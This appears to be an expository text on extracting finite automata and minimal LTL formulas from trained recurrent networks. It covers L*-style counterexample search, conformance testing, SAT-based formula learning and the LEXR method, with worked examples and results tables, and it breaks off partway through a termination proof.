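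A probably approximately correct guarantee is useful when rare mistakes do little harm and the inputs stay much the same. It is weaker when an attacker may be looking for inputs that the network mishandles, because the attacker doesn't sample words from the distribution D. It is also inadequate if the inputs change after the test or if one rare mistake would be serious. Basing D on real inputs can weaken the guarantee further in these cases, because the unusual words that a user worries about may hardly ever occur in it.

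Chen and colleagues instead replaced random inputs with a concolic tester to reach rare paths. This is a program that runs the software, changes one of the software's decisions and works out an input that leads down the new path. Successive paths aren't independent, because the tester builds on what it has already explored. They therefore treat a batch of paths as a single draw and restart the tester after each batch. Their guarantee is about the tester. With the stated confidence, the probability that another run with the same search strategy and batch size will find an error is less than ε. This claim is narrower than "the program is 95% correct", but it matches what the test supports.

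Anyone reporting an extracted automaton or formula could likewise give the rule for choosing the length and symbols of the random words, along with ε and δ. It would also help to report how many of the random words the network accepted, because if it accepted none, the test could not have distinguished the network from one that rejects everything.

Even with a good choice of D, the last few disagreements can be hard to find. Weiss and colleagues object that random sampling may take a long time when the network and the automaton are already similar. If they disagree on one word in 10,000, the algorithm must draw 10,000 words on average to find a counterexample, and a test of 74 words will miss the difference more than 99% of the time.

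## Can a directed search find disagreements that random sampling misses?

Weiss and colleagues use the network's state vectors to choose which words to try, rather than sampling words at random. Membership queries need only the network's accept-or-reject outputs, but the equivalence query is white-box. They compare the L* conjecture with a second automaton, the abstraction, whose states are cells of the network's state space. These cells change during the search, whereas those of Omlin and Giles are fixed. Weiss and colleagues use the abstraction only to find counterexamples and return the conjecture, having found that the abstraction was often less accurate.

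### Following two automata at once

At first, a single cell covers the whole state space. The search starts with the empty word, which leaves the network in its starting state s₀ and the conjecture in its start state. It then adds each symbol in turn and records which cell contains the network's new state and which state the conjecture reaches. It tries shorter words first and extends a word only if that word was the first to reach its cell. Each cell therefore takes its verdict and its transitions from a single network state.

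L* always proposes the smallest DFA for a language, so no two states of the conjecture are equivalent. If the abstraction and the conjecture define the same language, each cell must correspond to exactly one state of the conjecture. (Several cells may correspond to the same state, because the abstraction need not be minimal.) The search looks for two kinds of conflict:

- In a classification conflict, the network and the conjecture give different verdicts on a word that the search has reached. The search returns this word to L* as a counterexample.
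- In a clustering conflict, two words u and v lead to the same cell but to different states of the conjecture. Either the conjecture is wrong, or the cell contains network states that belong apart.

The search uses the network's classifications to resolve a clustering conflict. Some suffix z separates the two states that u and v reach in the conjecture, so the conjecture accepts exactly one of uz and vz. The abstraction classifies both words the same way, because u and v lead to the same cell. At least one of the two automata must be wrong, so the search runs uz and vz through the network. If the network classifies either word differently from the conjecture, that word is a counterexample. Otherwise, the abstraction is wrong, and the search splits the cell and starts again.

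Suppose a network accepts exactly the words containing *ab*, and L* has proposed the correct three-state DFA. The empty word and *a* share the only cell but lead to different states of the conjecture, 0 and 1. The suffix *b* separates these states. The network rejects *b* and accepts *ab*, as the conjecture does, so the cell needs to be split. If the network had accepted *b*, then *b* would have been a counterexample.

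### Splitting one cell at a time

Weiss and colleagues split a cell using a support-vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points by as wide a margin as it can. They train it to separate the network state that caused the conflict from the other states recorded in the cell. The boundary can curve around that state and include similar states that the search has not yet reached. Each split adds only one cell, however many entries the state vector has, which avoids the quadrillion cells that the equal-interval technique produced on the same networks. Sometimes the SVM separates the conflicting state from only some of the others, and a later conflict can then trigger another split.

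A search that starts with one cell can stop before it finds a disagreement. In the running example, the first conjecture is "reject everything". The network rejects the empty word, *a*, *b* and *c*, and all four lead to the only cell and to the conjecture's only state. The search therefore finds no conflict and stops, although the network accepts *ab*.

Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against this. The user supplies one word that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and the method checks both at every equivalence query. The method also makes the first split much finer than the later ones. It finds the d entries of the state vector in which the conflicting states differ most and divides the cell in two along each, giving up to 2^d cells. In the experiments d was 10, so the first split could create 1,024 cells.

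### What a counterexample proves, and what agreement doesn't

The method returns a word only after checking that the network and the conjecture disagree on it, so badly drawn cells can waste time but can't produce a false counterexample. It also picks the shortest counterexample available, since long ones often made the conjecture much larger without making it more accurate on other words.

Agreement between the conjecture and the abstraction is much weaker evidence. The search follows only the first network state to reach each cell. If another state in that cell leads to different verdicts a few symbols later, the search may never try the words that would reveal the difference. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee that the conjecture matches the network. Unlike a passed random test, agreement also gives no bound on the error. In one experiment, the method accepted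 a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language, and the automaton was a poor match for the network. Weiss and colleagues suggest using a larger d when this happens.

### Results on simple languages

Weiss and colleagues first trained one GRU network on each of the seven Tomita grammars. The method returned the intended DFA for every network in under two seconds.

They then generated nine random ten-state DFAs over three letters and trained a GRU network on each. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random words, even at a length of 1,000 letters. However, six of the nine runs reached the 30-second time limit, so they returned a conjecture that had not passed its equivalence query. Across a wider set of 54 networks, which included LSTMs, 36 runs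 ended in agreement on exactly the intended DFA.

### Balanced parentheses

Weiss and colleagues compared directed search with random sampling on balanced parentheses with the letters a to z scattered among them. They trained a GRU and an LSTM network on words nested up to 11 deep. Both searches received the same two words from the user and had 400 seconds each. The random sampler tried up to 1,000 words of each length, starting with the shortest.

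| Network | Search | Deepest nesting the automaton handled | Agreement with the network on the training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | directed | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | directed | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random | 3 | 94.19% |

Because the language isn't regular, L* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some depth, and each counterexample typically raised that depth by one. On the LSTM network, the directed search found *((()))* in 3.1 seconds. Random sampling took 231.5 seconds to find a word of the same depth, and that word was 24 symbols long.

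Uniform sampling rarely produces balanced, nested parentheses, which explains the difference. With 28 symbols, only about one random ten-symbol word in 4,600 has *(())* as its sequence of parentheses, and only about one in three million has *((()))*. The directed search doesn't depend on these odds, because it builds words one symbol at a time and extends those that reach new cells. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, though. A sampler that generated balanced words and slightly corrupted some of them, as the program that generated the training data did, would have produced deeply nested words far more often.

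The directed search also found the unbalanced word that the GRU network accepts. The next automaton began to reproduce this error, so it was no longer correct up to any fixed depth. The random sampler found no unbalanced word that the network accepts.

### Networks that had learned something else

The directed search found the counterexample *25.net* in 1.6 seconds, even though the email network had perfect training and test scores. The network misclassified three of the seven counterexamples the search generated, and only the conjecture was wrong on the other four. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds apart from the word the user had supplied.

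However, the result was useless as a description of the email network. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton that had 134 states and classified the training words with close to chance accuracy. The search found a counterexample within five seconds, but L* had not finished its next conjecture when time ran out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned.

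Other runs timed out with automata that matched their networks more closely. One LSTM network, which also had perfect training and test scores, learned a language in which the digits 1 to 5 must all appear in order, with letters anywhere among them. L* proposed the intended automaton after 9.5 seconds, and the search took another 85 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepts *aca11*. By the time limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on at least 99.9% of sampled words. For a GRU network trained on simple JSON lists, L* produced a 441-state automaton that agreed with the network on every sampled word.

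None of the three automata passed an equivalence query, but two were accurate and one was nearly worthless. A timeout therefore gives little information about an automaton's accuracy, so the user has to measure that separately.

### Cheaper ways to split

Training an SVM for every split takes time. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026) instead separate two conflicting states with the plane halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. This needs only a few vector operations and no training.

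Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on 27 LSTM and 27 GRU networks, each with 16 units and trained on a small regular language, with a limit of ten seconds per run. The extracted DFA matched the network with an accuracy that rounded to 1.00 for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. Replacing the planes with SVMs made extraction significantly slower, although many runs reached the time limit with both planes and SVMs. The tests used every word up to 10 or 15 symbols long, depending on the alphabet. The search for counterexamples used the same range of words, so the accuracies provide little evidence about longer words.

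The worst result was for the language of binary words whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The smallest DFA for this language has 32 states, because it must remember the last five symbols. The LSTM network was 99% accurate on the language, but the extracted 28-state DFA matched the network on only 68% of words.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) combine L* with an abstraction of internal representations to extract DFAs from encoder-only transformers. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle learn from recorded data instead of queries so that they can handle very large or infinite alphabets. L* can't handle such alphabets because its table needs a row for every symbol after every state.

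### Using the conjecture to choose the tests

A directed search can use the conjecture, rather than the network's states, to choose test words. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) do this in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, using methods from conformance testing, a branch of software testing that checks whether a program's behaviour matches a model. Muškardin (2024) explains the methods and reports the experiments in more detail in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*.

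The classic technique, the W-method, can prove that a black box matches a DFA, provided that the user knows an upper limit m on the number of states in the black box. Each test word has three parts:

1. a prefix that follows one transition of the conjecture;
2. a middle part, which can be any word of up to m − n symbols, where n is the number of states in the conjecture;
3. a suffix from a set that separates every pair of states in the conjecture.

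The middle part can reach states that the conjecture lacks, and the suffix checks which state the word has reached. The three-state DFA of the running example has nine transitions and two suffixes (the empty suffix and *b*), which gives 18 test words if m is 3, 59,040 if m is 10, and about 3.5 billion if m is 20. The user of a trained network rarely knows m, and no finite m exists if the network's language isn't regular.

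Muškardin and colleagues therefore use a randomised version, Random-W. For each state of the conjecture, it generates a fixed number of tests, each consisting of a prefix that leads to the state, a random middle part and a randomly chosen separating suffix. Random-W needs only the network's verdicts, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of states, but it can't prove that the conjecture matches the network.

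Random-W helps most when the interesting behaviour starts after a rare prefix. The network discussed earlier accepts only words that begin with *abcabc*, and only one random word in 729 does. Once L* has found the eight-state DFA, Random-W starts an eighth of its tests with *abcabc*, so it examines what the network does after that prefix about 90 times as often as random sampling does. Before L* has found those states, Random-W has no such advantage, because when the conjecture is "reject everything" there is only one state to start from and the tests are ordinary random words. Rare accepting words are therefore still hard to find, and an accepted word supplied by the user is still valuable.

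### White-box and black-box searches compared

Muškardin compared three searches for counterexamples on LSTM and GRU networks trained on the Tomita grammars. The white-box search used the original code by Weiss and colleagues, the random search followed Mayr and Yovine, and the third search used guided tests. Each network had two layers of 50 units and perfect training and test accuracy, and each extraction was limited to 500 seconds. Muškardin repeated the experiments and reported a typical run for each language. Each cell below gives the number of counterexamples found, then the number of states in the final automaton.

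| Tomita grammar | States in the intended DFA | White-box | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1; 2 | 4; 25 | 11; 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 2; 3 | 3; 8 | 11; 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 3; 5 | 3; 5 | 85; 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 1; 4 | 1; 4 | 1; 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3; 5 | 6; 32 | 115; 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 67; 11,975 | 6; 318 | 121; 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 1; 2 | 1; 5 | 7; 33 |

The guided search found 351 counterexamples in total, against 78 for the white-box search and 24 for random sampling. It revealed mistakes by every network except the one for the fourth grammar. On the seventh grammar, the white-box search stopped at a two-state automaton, although the intended language requires five states. It stopped early because, as described earlier, the white-box search ends once the abstraction and the conjecture agree, even if it has time left.

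Muškardin treats the size of the automaton as a measure of its accuracy, which is reasonable up to a point because L* adds a state only when the network's classifications require it. If one search returns 5 states and another returns 3,945, the network's language needs at least 3,945, so the smaller automaton must be wrong about some words. But the larger automaton isn't necessarily right about more of the words a user will meet, and Muškardin didn't compare the automata's error rates in this experiment.

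In another run on the third grammar, guided testing needed far fewer words than random sampling to find the network's mistakes. Both methods led L* to the intended five-state DFA within two counterexamples. Guided testing then needed 1,428 words to find a mistake by the network, and random sampling needed 33,929. A PAC test with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 uses only 6,685 words in round three, so it would have accepted the five-state DFA before reaching the mistake that random sampling found. After the first mistake, guided testing found each new counterexample within 124 words, because each new state gave it another place to start. Random sampling still needed at least 20,000.

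On balanced parentheses, the white-box search found only two counterexamples, *))* and *(())*, before it accepted a conjecture. Weiss and colleagues reached depth eight with the same method but on different networks, so its success seems to depend heavily on the network. Starting from the accepted conjecture, Random-W found six more counterexamples, each in less than five seconds. A variant that favours symbols which change the conjecture's state found each of its counterexamples in at most 0.03 seconds. It suits this language especially well because letters never change the state and parentheses usually do.

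Random sampling also found two counterexamples on balanced parentheses and then accepted a conjecture with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Random-W refuted that conjecture after testing 15 words and needed 166 words on average for each of six counterexamples. This is consistent with the PAC guarantee, which covers only words drawn from the chosen distribution. Guided tests come from a distribution that changes with every conjecture, so they give no such guarantee. A user who wants both a guided search and a PAC guarantee could run the guided tests first and then a separate random test on the resulting conjecture.

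### When more counterexamples help

A more powerful search is better for finding a network's mistakes, but it can make the description much harder to read. Entrants in the 2023 TAYSIR competition had to produce simple surrogates of trained recurrent networks and transformers. The surrogates were judged on both their accuracy and the computing resources they used. The black-box method won, and Muškardin reports that applying it to transformers was trivial. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) sometimes replaced L* with KV, a related algorithm that takes n rounds to reach n states and is therefore easy to stop early.

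On one of the competition's networks, an eight-state DFA made no errors on the organisers' hidden test words, yet stronger testing also produced a ten-state version. On another, an 18-state DFA had an error of 0.0002%, and stronger testing found many more counterexamples, which made the DFA substantially larger. On a third, increasing the DFA from 200 states to 7,708 reduced the error only from 0.12% to 0.075%.

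## How does a constraint solver find the smallest formula that fits a set of examples?

L* builds an automaton from the answers to queries it chooses. Most methods for learning LTL formulas instead start from a finite set of words already labelled "accept" or "reject", and look for the smallest formula that is true on every accepted word and false on every rejected one. The problem is the same whether the labels come from a network, a log file or a person. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) uses a SAT solver for the search, which is a program that finds values that make a propositional formula true or shows that there are none. LEXR uses the same algorithm with a small change for finite words.

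### What "smallest" means

Size again means the number of distinct sub-formulas, so (a U G b) ∨ X G b has size six, because G b occurs twice but counts once. Its syntax tree has eight nodes. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) notes that a formula's tree can have exponentially more nodes than distinct sub-formulas. Some learners count tree nodes instead, so sizes from different papers are not always comparable.

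Finding a formula that fits the examples would be easy if it didn't have to be the smallest. The formula X X b distinguishes *cab* from *cac*, and X X true distinguishes *cab* from *ca*, because only *cab* has a third position. Formulas like these can distinguish any two different non-empty words. For each accepted word, we can join the formulas that distinguish it from each rejected word with "and", then join the results with "or". The resulting formula fits every example, but it only lists differences between them and would not help classify a new word.

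This construction also shows that some formula always fits, provided no word has both labels. Lutz and Neider (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning via Linear Temporal Logic*, warn that contradictory labels make the task unsolvable. A trained acceptor can't produce them, because it always gives the same word the same label.

### The encoding

To look for a formula of size n, Neider and Gavran number its sub-formulas from 1 to n, so that every operator has a higher number than the parts it applies to. Sub-formula 1 is therefore always a single symbol, and sub-formula n is the whole formula. The solver has to find values for four groups of true-or-false variables:

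- label(i, λ) is true if sub-formula i has the label λ, which is either a symbol or one of the eight operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U.
- left(i, j) is true if sub-formula j is the left part of sub-formula i, or its only part.
- right(i, j) is true if sub-formula j is the right part of sub-formula i.
- val(w, i, t) is true if sub-formula i is true at position t of the example word w.

The first clauses ensure that the values describe a formula. Every sub-formula has exactly one label, and sub-formula 1 is a symbol. Every later sub-formula has exactly one left part and one right part, but a part has no effect if the label doesn't need it. Users can add their own clauses here, for example to forbid U.

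The next clauses give the labels their meaning. If label(i, a) is true, then val(w, i, t) is true exactly where w has an a. For X and F, on a word w with m positions, the clauses are:

label(i, X) ∧ left(i, j) → [val(w, i, t) ↔ val(w, j, t + 1) for every t < m] ∧ ¬val(w, i, m)

label(i, F) ∧ left(i, j) → [val(w, i, t) ↔ val(w, j, t) ∨ val(w, j, t + 1) ∨ … ∨ val(w, j, m) for every t ≤ m]

The encoding contains a copy of each clause for every example word and every pair of numbers j < i. The clause for U works like the one for F, but also requires the left part to be true until the right part is. A final clause for each word fixes the value of the whole formula at the first position. This clause is val(w, n, 1) if the word is accepted and ¬val(w, n, 1) if it is rejected.

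These are the clauses for finite words. Neider and Gavran's examples are infinite words that end in a loop, so their X at the last position refers to the start of the loop. Ghosh and Neider adapted the clause because X is false at the end of a finite word, which gives the ¬val(w, i, m) above. This can change whether a formula is true. For example, F X b is true if *ba* repeats forever, because another *b* follows the *a*, but it is false on the finite word *ba*.

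### A search with four words

Suppose the accepted words are *ab* and *cab*, and the rejected words are *ba* and *ac*. For n = 1 and n = 2, the solver reports that no values satisfy all the clauses. For n = 3, one solution labels the sub-formulas b, X and F in that order, which gives F X b. The table gives the values of the val variables in this solution, with one digit per position in the word.

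| Sub-formula | *ab* (accept) | *cab* (accept) | *ba* (reject) | *ac* (reject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: b | 01 | 001 | 10 | 00 |
| 2: X b | 10 | 010 | 00 | 00 |
| 3: F X b | 10 | 110 | 00 | 00 |

The first digit of each entry in the bottom row is the formula's verdict on the word, and all four verdicts match the labels.

This search uses 66 variables at n = 3. Of these, 33 are for the labels (three sub-formulas with eleven possible labels each), three are for left parts, three are for right parts, and 27 are for the values of the three sub-formulas at nine positions. With k symbols in the alphabet and M positions across all the examples, the search uses n(k + 8) + n(n − 1) + nM variables. For 200 words of ten symbols each, a search for a formula of size eight over the same alphabet uses 16,144 variables.

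The solver could also have returned F G b, which is true if the last symbol is b. This formula also has size three and fits all four words, but it disagrees with F X b on *aba*. The formula from the running example, F(a ∧ X b), fits as well but has size five. Neider and Gavran have no rule for choosing between formulas of the same size, though a user can ask the solver for more solutions. A learner that could ask for the label of *aba* could rule out one of the two size-three formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) studies this kind of query.

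### Why the result is minimal

Neider and Gavran start with formulas of size n = 1 and increase n by one until the solver finds a formula that fits the examples. Each failure proves that no formula of that size fits, so the first formula found is a smallest one. The search always ends because some formula fits.

LEXR uses a binary search over n instead. This works because if a formula φ fits, then φ ∧ φ also fits and has exactly one more sub-formula. So if the solver succeeds at some n, it would also succeed at every larger n, and a binary search can find the smallest n that works. It may need fewer calls to the solver than counting upwards, but some of those calls can use a larger n than necessary.

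### The cost of finding the smallest formula

The number of possible formulas grows much faster with formula size than the number of variables does. With three symbols and eight operators, the encoding allows 891 ways to label and connect three sub-formulas, 3.8 million for five, and about 18 trillion for eight, though many of these describe equivalent formulas. A SAT solver can rule out huge numbers of them at once, but it can't always do so quickly.

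No algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general unless P = NP. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) studied formulas restricted to a subset of the operators. They found polynomial-time algorithms when the subset contains none of four pairs: X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, and G with ∨. For every other subset, the problem is NP-complete, even with an alphabet of two or three letters. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves hardness for full LTL on infinite words by translating SAT problems into LTL learning problems, the reverse of Neider and Gavran's translation.

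Accepting a slightly larger formula makes the search easier only in some cases. For formulas with only X and ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose result is at most three times the minimum size, but they also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the minimum unless P = NP. For DFAs learned from a fixed sample, *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) cites a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a polynomial factor of the smallest size.

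Neider and Gavran tested their algorithm on 192 samples generated from common LTL patterns, with ten symbols in each word. The SAT learner often ran out of time once a sample had more than about 2,000 symbols, or 200 words. Longer words are a bigger problem than more words, because doubling the length of every word increases the bound on the size of the encoding about eightfold, while doubling the number of words only doubles it. The eightfold growth comes mainly from the clause for U, which compares many positions.

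LEXR's samples contain only counterexamples, so formula size is probably the tighter limit. In one experiment, the expected formula was F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), which has size eight, and LEXR did not find it in 400 seconds.

Small formulas can still be informative. Neider and Gavran examined a leader-election protocol in which computers can end up following different leaders because of an unlucky order of messages. They gave the SAT learner 20 event sequences that ended in disagreement and 20 that ended in agreement. It returned a formula meaning that computer 1 received no message from computer 2 before committing to a leader. That was exactly the difference between the two cases, but preparing the examples took considerable manual work.

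### Giving up minimality

Neider and Gavran's second algorithm runs the SAT learner only on small subsets of the examples. It collects the resulting formulas until, for every pair of an accepted word and a rejected word, at least one formula is true on the accepted word and false on the rejected one. A standard algorithm then arranges these formulas in a decision tree, where whether a formula is true on a word determines which formula to check next. The tree classifies every example correctly and is equivalent to an LTL formula, but not necessarily a smallest one.

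With the best settings, this algorithm finished on all 192 samples in an average of 21 seconds. Its formulas averaged 1.41 times the size of the SAT learner's. About 70% were the same size, and a few were four times as large. Larger subsets produced smaller trees but took longer, and some runs timed out.

### Faster learners

Several newer learners build formulas from the smallest upwards instead of using a solver. They store each formula's values on the examples as rows of bits, like those in the table above. Shifting the row for b one place to the left gives the row for X b, so 001 becomes 010. To apply F, the learner combines a row with shifted copies of itself, so 010 and 100 give 110. If two formulas have the same rows on every example, the learner needs to keep only one, because swapping one for the other inside a larger formula wouldn't change the larger formula's values on those examples.

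In *LTL learning on GPUs*, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024) run this search on graphics processors, which can evaluate many formulas at once. If a sample is too large, their learner divides it, finds a formula for each part and combines them. The combined formula is correct on all the examples but can be larger than necessary.

*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a tool that reaches similar speeds on an ordinary processor. Bolt enumerates formulas with up to eight tree nodes, since there are too many larger ones to continue. It then combines these formulas using only ∧ and ∨. For this step it needs only the first bit of each row, which records whether the formula holds on the whole word, and this saves a lot of memory. At each size, Bolt keeps only the 100 combinations that classify the most examples correctly.

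Suppose we add *cb* to the rejected words in the earlier example. F X b now wrongly accepts *cb*. F a rejects *cb* but wrongly accepts *ba* and *ac*. Their conjunction, F a ∧ F X b, classifies all five words correctly. It has size six, one more than F(a ∧ X b), so combining formulas this way can miss the smallest one.

Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with the graphics-processor learner and with Scarlet. Raha, Roy and colleagues designed Scarlet for formulas without U and described it in *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*. The words had 16 to 64 positions, and each learner had 60 seconds per task. The second comparison leaves out the longest words, which the graphics-processor learner couldn't handle. Times and sizes are averages over the tasks each learner solved.

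| Comparison | Learner | Tasks solved | Time | Size relative to the shortest known formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,595 tasks | Scarlet | 11,468 | 4.21 s | 1.15 |
| 15,595 tasks | Bolt | 14,374 | 2.05 s | 1.01 |
| 11,038 tasks | Graphics processor | 10,948 | 2.48 s | 1.09 |
| 11,038 tasks | Bolt | 10,259 | 2.56 s | 1.02 |

The last column compares each formula with the shortest one that any of the learners found, so it doesn't show how far Bolt's formulas are from the true minimum size. Bathie and colleagues also caution against comparing Bolt's formula sizes with those of the graphics-processor learner, which uses fewer operators.

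In one of the hardest groups of tasks, each task had a single accepted word and many rejected words that differed from it in only a few places. Bolt solved 304 of these 500 tasks and Scarlet solved three. Someone testing a network could easily produce this kind of sample, because making small changes to an accepted word is a natural way to look for mistakes.

### Learners that tolerate errors

Neider and Gavran's algorithms and Bolt look for formulas that agree with every label, while Neider and Roy list Scarlet and the graphics-processor learner as able to handle noisy labels too. They also describe Gaglione and colleagues' noise-tolerant version of the SAT encoding, which uses a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver must satisfy some clauses and satisfies as many of the others as it can. Here the clauses that describe a formula are compulsory and those that require it to fit the examples are optional,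 so the solver finds a formula that misclassifies as few examples as possible. A network's verdicts aren't noisy in the usual sense, but ignoring a few odd ones might give a much shorter formula. However, the odd verdicts may be the mistakes the user wants to find, such as the email network's acceptance of *25.net*.

Neural learners replace the true-or-false choices with adjustable numbers and train them on the examples. Walke, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*, built a network from soft versions of the LTL operators and converted its weights into a formula. The raw formulas had an average size of more than three million, which standard simplification tools reduced to 17. Rounding the weights can also change what the network computes. Wan and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Learning of LTLf Formulae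 by Faithful LTLf Encoding*, designed an encoding whose learned weights correspond directly to a formula, and reported up to 7% better accuracy than earlier methods. Neider and Roy list this method and an earlier neural one as having no guarantees.

Ghosh and Neider designed LEXR so that another learner could replace the SAT-based one. Its PAC guarantee would still hold, because the random test depends only on how the formula classifies sequences, not on how the learner found it. With Bolt, LEXR could no longer guarantee that its formula is the smallest that fits the counterexamples. With a neural learner, it could also propose a formula that misclassifies a counterexample it has already found.

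## How does LEXR produce a formula that explains a network?

LEXR, short for "LTL explains RNNs", combines the constraint solver with the random test. A learner proposes the smallest LTL formula that fits the labelled words collected so far, and a verifier compares the formula with the network on random words. If the formula and the network disagree on a word, the learner adds it to the examples and tries again. If they agree on every word tested, LEXR returns the formula. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, had already used a SAT-based learner in such a loop, with an oracle that supplied a counterexample whenever the formula was wrong. No such oracle exists for a trained network, so Ghosh and Neider use the random test that Mayr and Yovine had paired with L*. They also let the user limit the explanation to a region.

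### The target inside a region

The user describes the region with an LTL formula ψ. For a network R, LEXR looks for a formula φ such that

L(φ) = L(R) ∩ L(ψ)

where L(φ) and L(ψ) are the sets of words that satisfy φ and ψ. The right-hand side is the target, which contains the words that the network accepts and that also lie in the region.

In Ghosh and Neider's example, the network accepts non-empty words made only of *a* or only of *b*, and the explanation for the region F *a* is G *a*. The network accepts *bb*, but G *a* rejects it because the word is outside the region. So when an explanation rejects a word, either the network rejects it or the word is outside the region.

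This target can make explanations longer. Suppose a network accepts exactly the words that contain an a, and the user asks about the region F b. The target is the set of words that contain both letters, so the smallest formula is F a ∧ F b, which has size five. If the formula only had to be right inside the region, F a would be enough, with size two, because every word there contains a b. But a reader can understand LEXR's longer formula without knowing the region.

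The region "true" contains every word and gives a global explanation. A user can also build a global explanation by asking about a region and its complement, then joining the two answers with "or". In the example above, the region F a gives G a and the region ¬F a gives G b, so G a ∨ G b describes the whole network. Each answer has size two, while the combined formula has size five and is much harder for a solver to find. However, the errors add up, so if each answer is wrong on less than 5% of random words, the combination is wrong on less than 10%.

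An exact formula for the target may be very large or may not exist, so LEXR accepts an approximate one that meets the PAC guarantee.

### Three membership tests

In each round, the verifier draws as many random words as the PAC formula requires. It checks whether the network accepts each word, whether the word lies in the region, and whether it satisfies the conjecture. A word's correct label is 1 if the network accepts it and it lies in the region, and 0 otherwise. The word is a counterexample if the conjecture gives it a different label.

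For the network and region in Ghosh and Neider's example, suppose the conjecture is the formula a, which is true if the first symbol is a:

| Word | Network | Region F a | Correct label | Conjecture a | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| *bb* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| *ba* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| *ab* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

The verifier sends *ab* to the learner with the label 0. The learner has no access to the network or the region and works only from labelled words like this one. The verifier can stop at the first counterexample, or go on and return several together. Several at once give the learner more information per round, but they also make the SAT problem larger. (Ghosh and Neider once call class 0 "accept" and class 1 "reject", but their definition of the network's language and their verifier both use 1 for accept, as here.)

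The verifier gets the network's verdict by running the word through it. Ghosh and Neider describe a table for evaluating the region and the conjecture on the word, with a row for each sub-formula and a column for each position, like the table of values in the SAT search. The verifier fills in the rows for the simplest sub-formulas first, and fills in each row from right to left because the temporal operators depend on later positions. For example, G φ is 1 at a position if φ is 1 there and either this is the last position or G φ is 1 at the next one.

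For G(a → X b) and the word *abac*, the table is:

| Sub-formula | 1: a | 2: b | 3: a | 4: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a → X b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G(a → X b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The word's verdict is the first entry of the bottom row, which is 0 because a c follows the second a. Each entry takes one or two look-ups, so the work is proportional to the size of the formula times the length of the word. A formula of size eight and a word of 20 symbols need 160 entries. Ghosh and Neider's prototype translates each formula into a DFA and runs the word through it instead of using this table. This gives the same verdicts, but the DFA can be far larger than the formula.

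### A run by hand

Suppose the network accepts exactly the words over {a, b, c} that contain an a, and the region is "true". The target is then the language of F a. One possible run is:

| Round | Conjecture | Counterexample | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | *ba* | 1 |
| 2 | b | *b* | 0 |
| 3 | X a | *a* | 1 |
| 4 | F a | none | |

In round 1 the learner has no examples, so any formula of size one will do, and it happens to choose a. This formula rejects *ba*, which contains an a but doesn't begin with one, while the network accepts it. Among the formulas of size one, only b is true on *ba*, so the learner proposes b next. That formula accepts the word *b*, which the network rejects.

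No formula of size one accepts *ba* and rejects *b*. At size two, both X a and F a do. Neider and Gavran's algorithm can return either, since they are the same size, and here it returns X a, which is true if the second symbol is a. The network accepts the word *a*, but X a rejects it because it has no second symbol. Once *a* is added to the examples, F a is the only formula of size two that fits all three. With ε and δ at 0.05, the verifier tests F a on 116 random words and finds no disagreement with the network, so LEXR returns it.

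A different random word could have changed the outcome. If the verifier had drawn *ca* in round 2 instead of *b*, both examples would have been labeled 1. The formula a → a, which is true on every word, has size two and fits both examples, so the learner might have proposed it. With long random words, it would probably have passed the next test, and LEXR would have returned "accept everything" for this network, the mistake described earlier.

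### What the theorem covers

Ghosh and Neider's theorem is that, given D, R, ψ, ε and δ, LEXR computes a formula whose error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that a run has returned a formula after m rounds, and adds up the probabilities that a bad conjecture passes in each round, which total at most δ. It therefore doesn't show that LEXR always returns a formula, although the theorem, read literally, implies this.

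Ghosh and Neider's abstract adds the condition that LTL can describe the network. They also say that the loop can run forever when LTL cannot express the target, but they don't prove that it stops when LTL can, though the proof needs only a few more steps.

Suppose some LTL formula of size n defines the target exactly:

1. Every label is correct for the target, so this formula fits every set of examples the learner will ever have.
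2. The learner always proposes a smallest formula that fits, so it never proposes one larger than n.
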